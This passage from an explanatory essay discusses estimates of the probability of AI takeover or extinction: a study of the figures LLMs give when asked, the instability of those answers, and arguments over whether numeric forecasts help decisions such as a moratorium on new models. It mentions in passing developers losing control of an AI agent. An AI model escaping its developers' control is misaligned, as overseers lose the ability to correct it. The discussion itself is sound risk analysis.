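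Two of his findings are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model priced at three cents per million input tokens answered 7.0%, compared with 13.2% for one priced at $16. Models also raised the upper end of their stated range by 2.7 percentage points with maximum reasoning compared with medium reasoning, although their best guess barely changed. Expensive models are usually more capable, so they might be judging the risk better, or they might remember more of what worried experts have written. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, although higher estimates might be expected if models were drawing on knowledge of their own growing abilities.

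Individual answers were not very stable either. About half of the variation among them came from asking the same model again, and the rest came from differences between models and settings. Kauk used one prompt in English, so the effect of another wording is unknown, but it could be large, as it was for the human answers.

Kauk suggests testing whether models still give an estimate of 10% when developers keep published estimates out of their training data. Until someone runs that test, the study mainly shows what answers people get when they ask a chatbot about extinction. This matters because people may repeat those answers in the next survey of public opinion.

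### Whether to give a number at all

Baum warned that there may be no experts on the probability of a takeover. Someone can know a lot about training neural networks without knowing anything useful about how civilizations end. Baum thought there might also be no experts on when LLMs will gain particular abilities. He advised researchers to consider, before running a survey, whether the answers would be good enough to justify it.

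Hinton seems to agree, although he gives a number himself. He told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Aaronson told Filan that if he were good at such predictions, he would be a billionaire investor, not a professor. He added that scientists make progress when they have a mathematical theory or data that can show they are wrong, but forecasts of extinction have neither.

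Waiting 77 years, until 2100, would do little to show whether Aaronson's 2% or Alexander's 33% was the better estimate, even if both are treated as forecasts of AI-caused extinction by then. If humanity had died out, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. If it had survived, the evidence would favour Aaronson's forecast by a ratio of only about 1.5 to 1, because his forecast gave survival a 98% chance and Alexander's gave it 67%.

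Even so, refusing to give numbers can hide disagreements. When Baum calls the probability of a takeover by the LLMs of 2024 "low", one reader may think of one in 20 and another of one in a million, and neither will notice that they disagree. Numbers also help people find the source of a disagreement. Two people who compare their estimates of the three factors may discover that they agree about extinction and differ only about LLMs, which they can then investigate.

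Decisions also depend on probabilities, and a rough number can be enough to make them when a word such as "low" is too vague. Yudkowsky has proposed a worldwide moratorium on new LLMs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. Baum objects that threatening the data centres of nuclear powers could raise the risk of nuclear war. If the policy added one percentage point to the risk of a war as bad as an AI takeover, it would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of takeover by more than one point. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 90% could easily believe that it would, but for someone who puts it at 2%, the moratorium would have to remove more than half of the risk.

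Much cheaper measures, such as testing models before release, can make sense whether the probability of extinction is 2% or 20%, so their supporters don't need to agree on a figure first. Forecasters can also build a track record on nearer questions, such as when AI agents will complete a week's research unaided or whether developers will lose control of one again. Poor forecasts of those events would be a reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of extinction less, though good ones would not prove it right.
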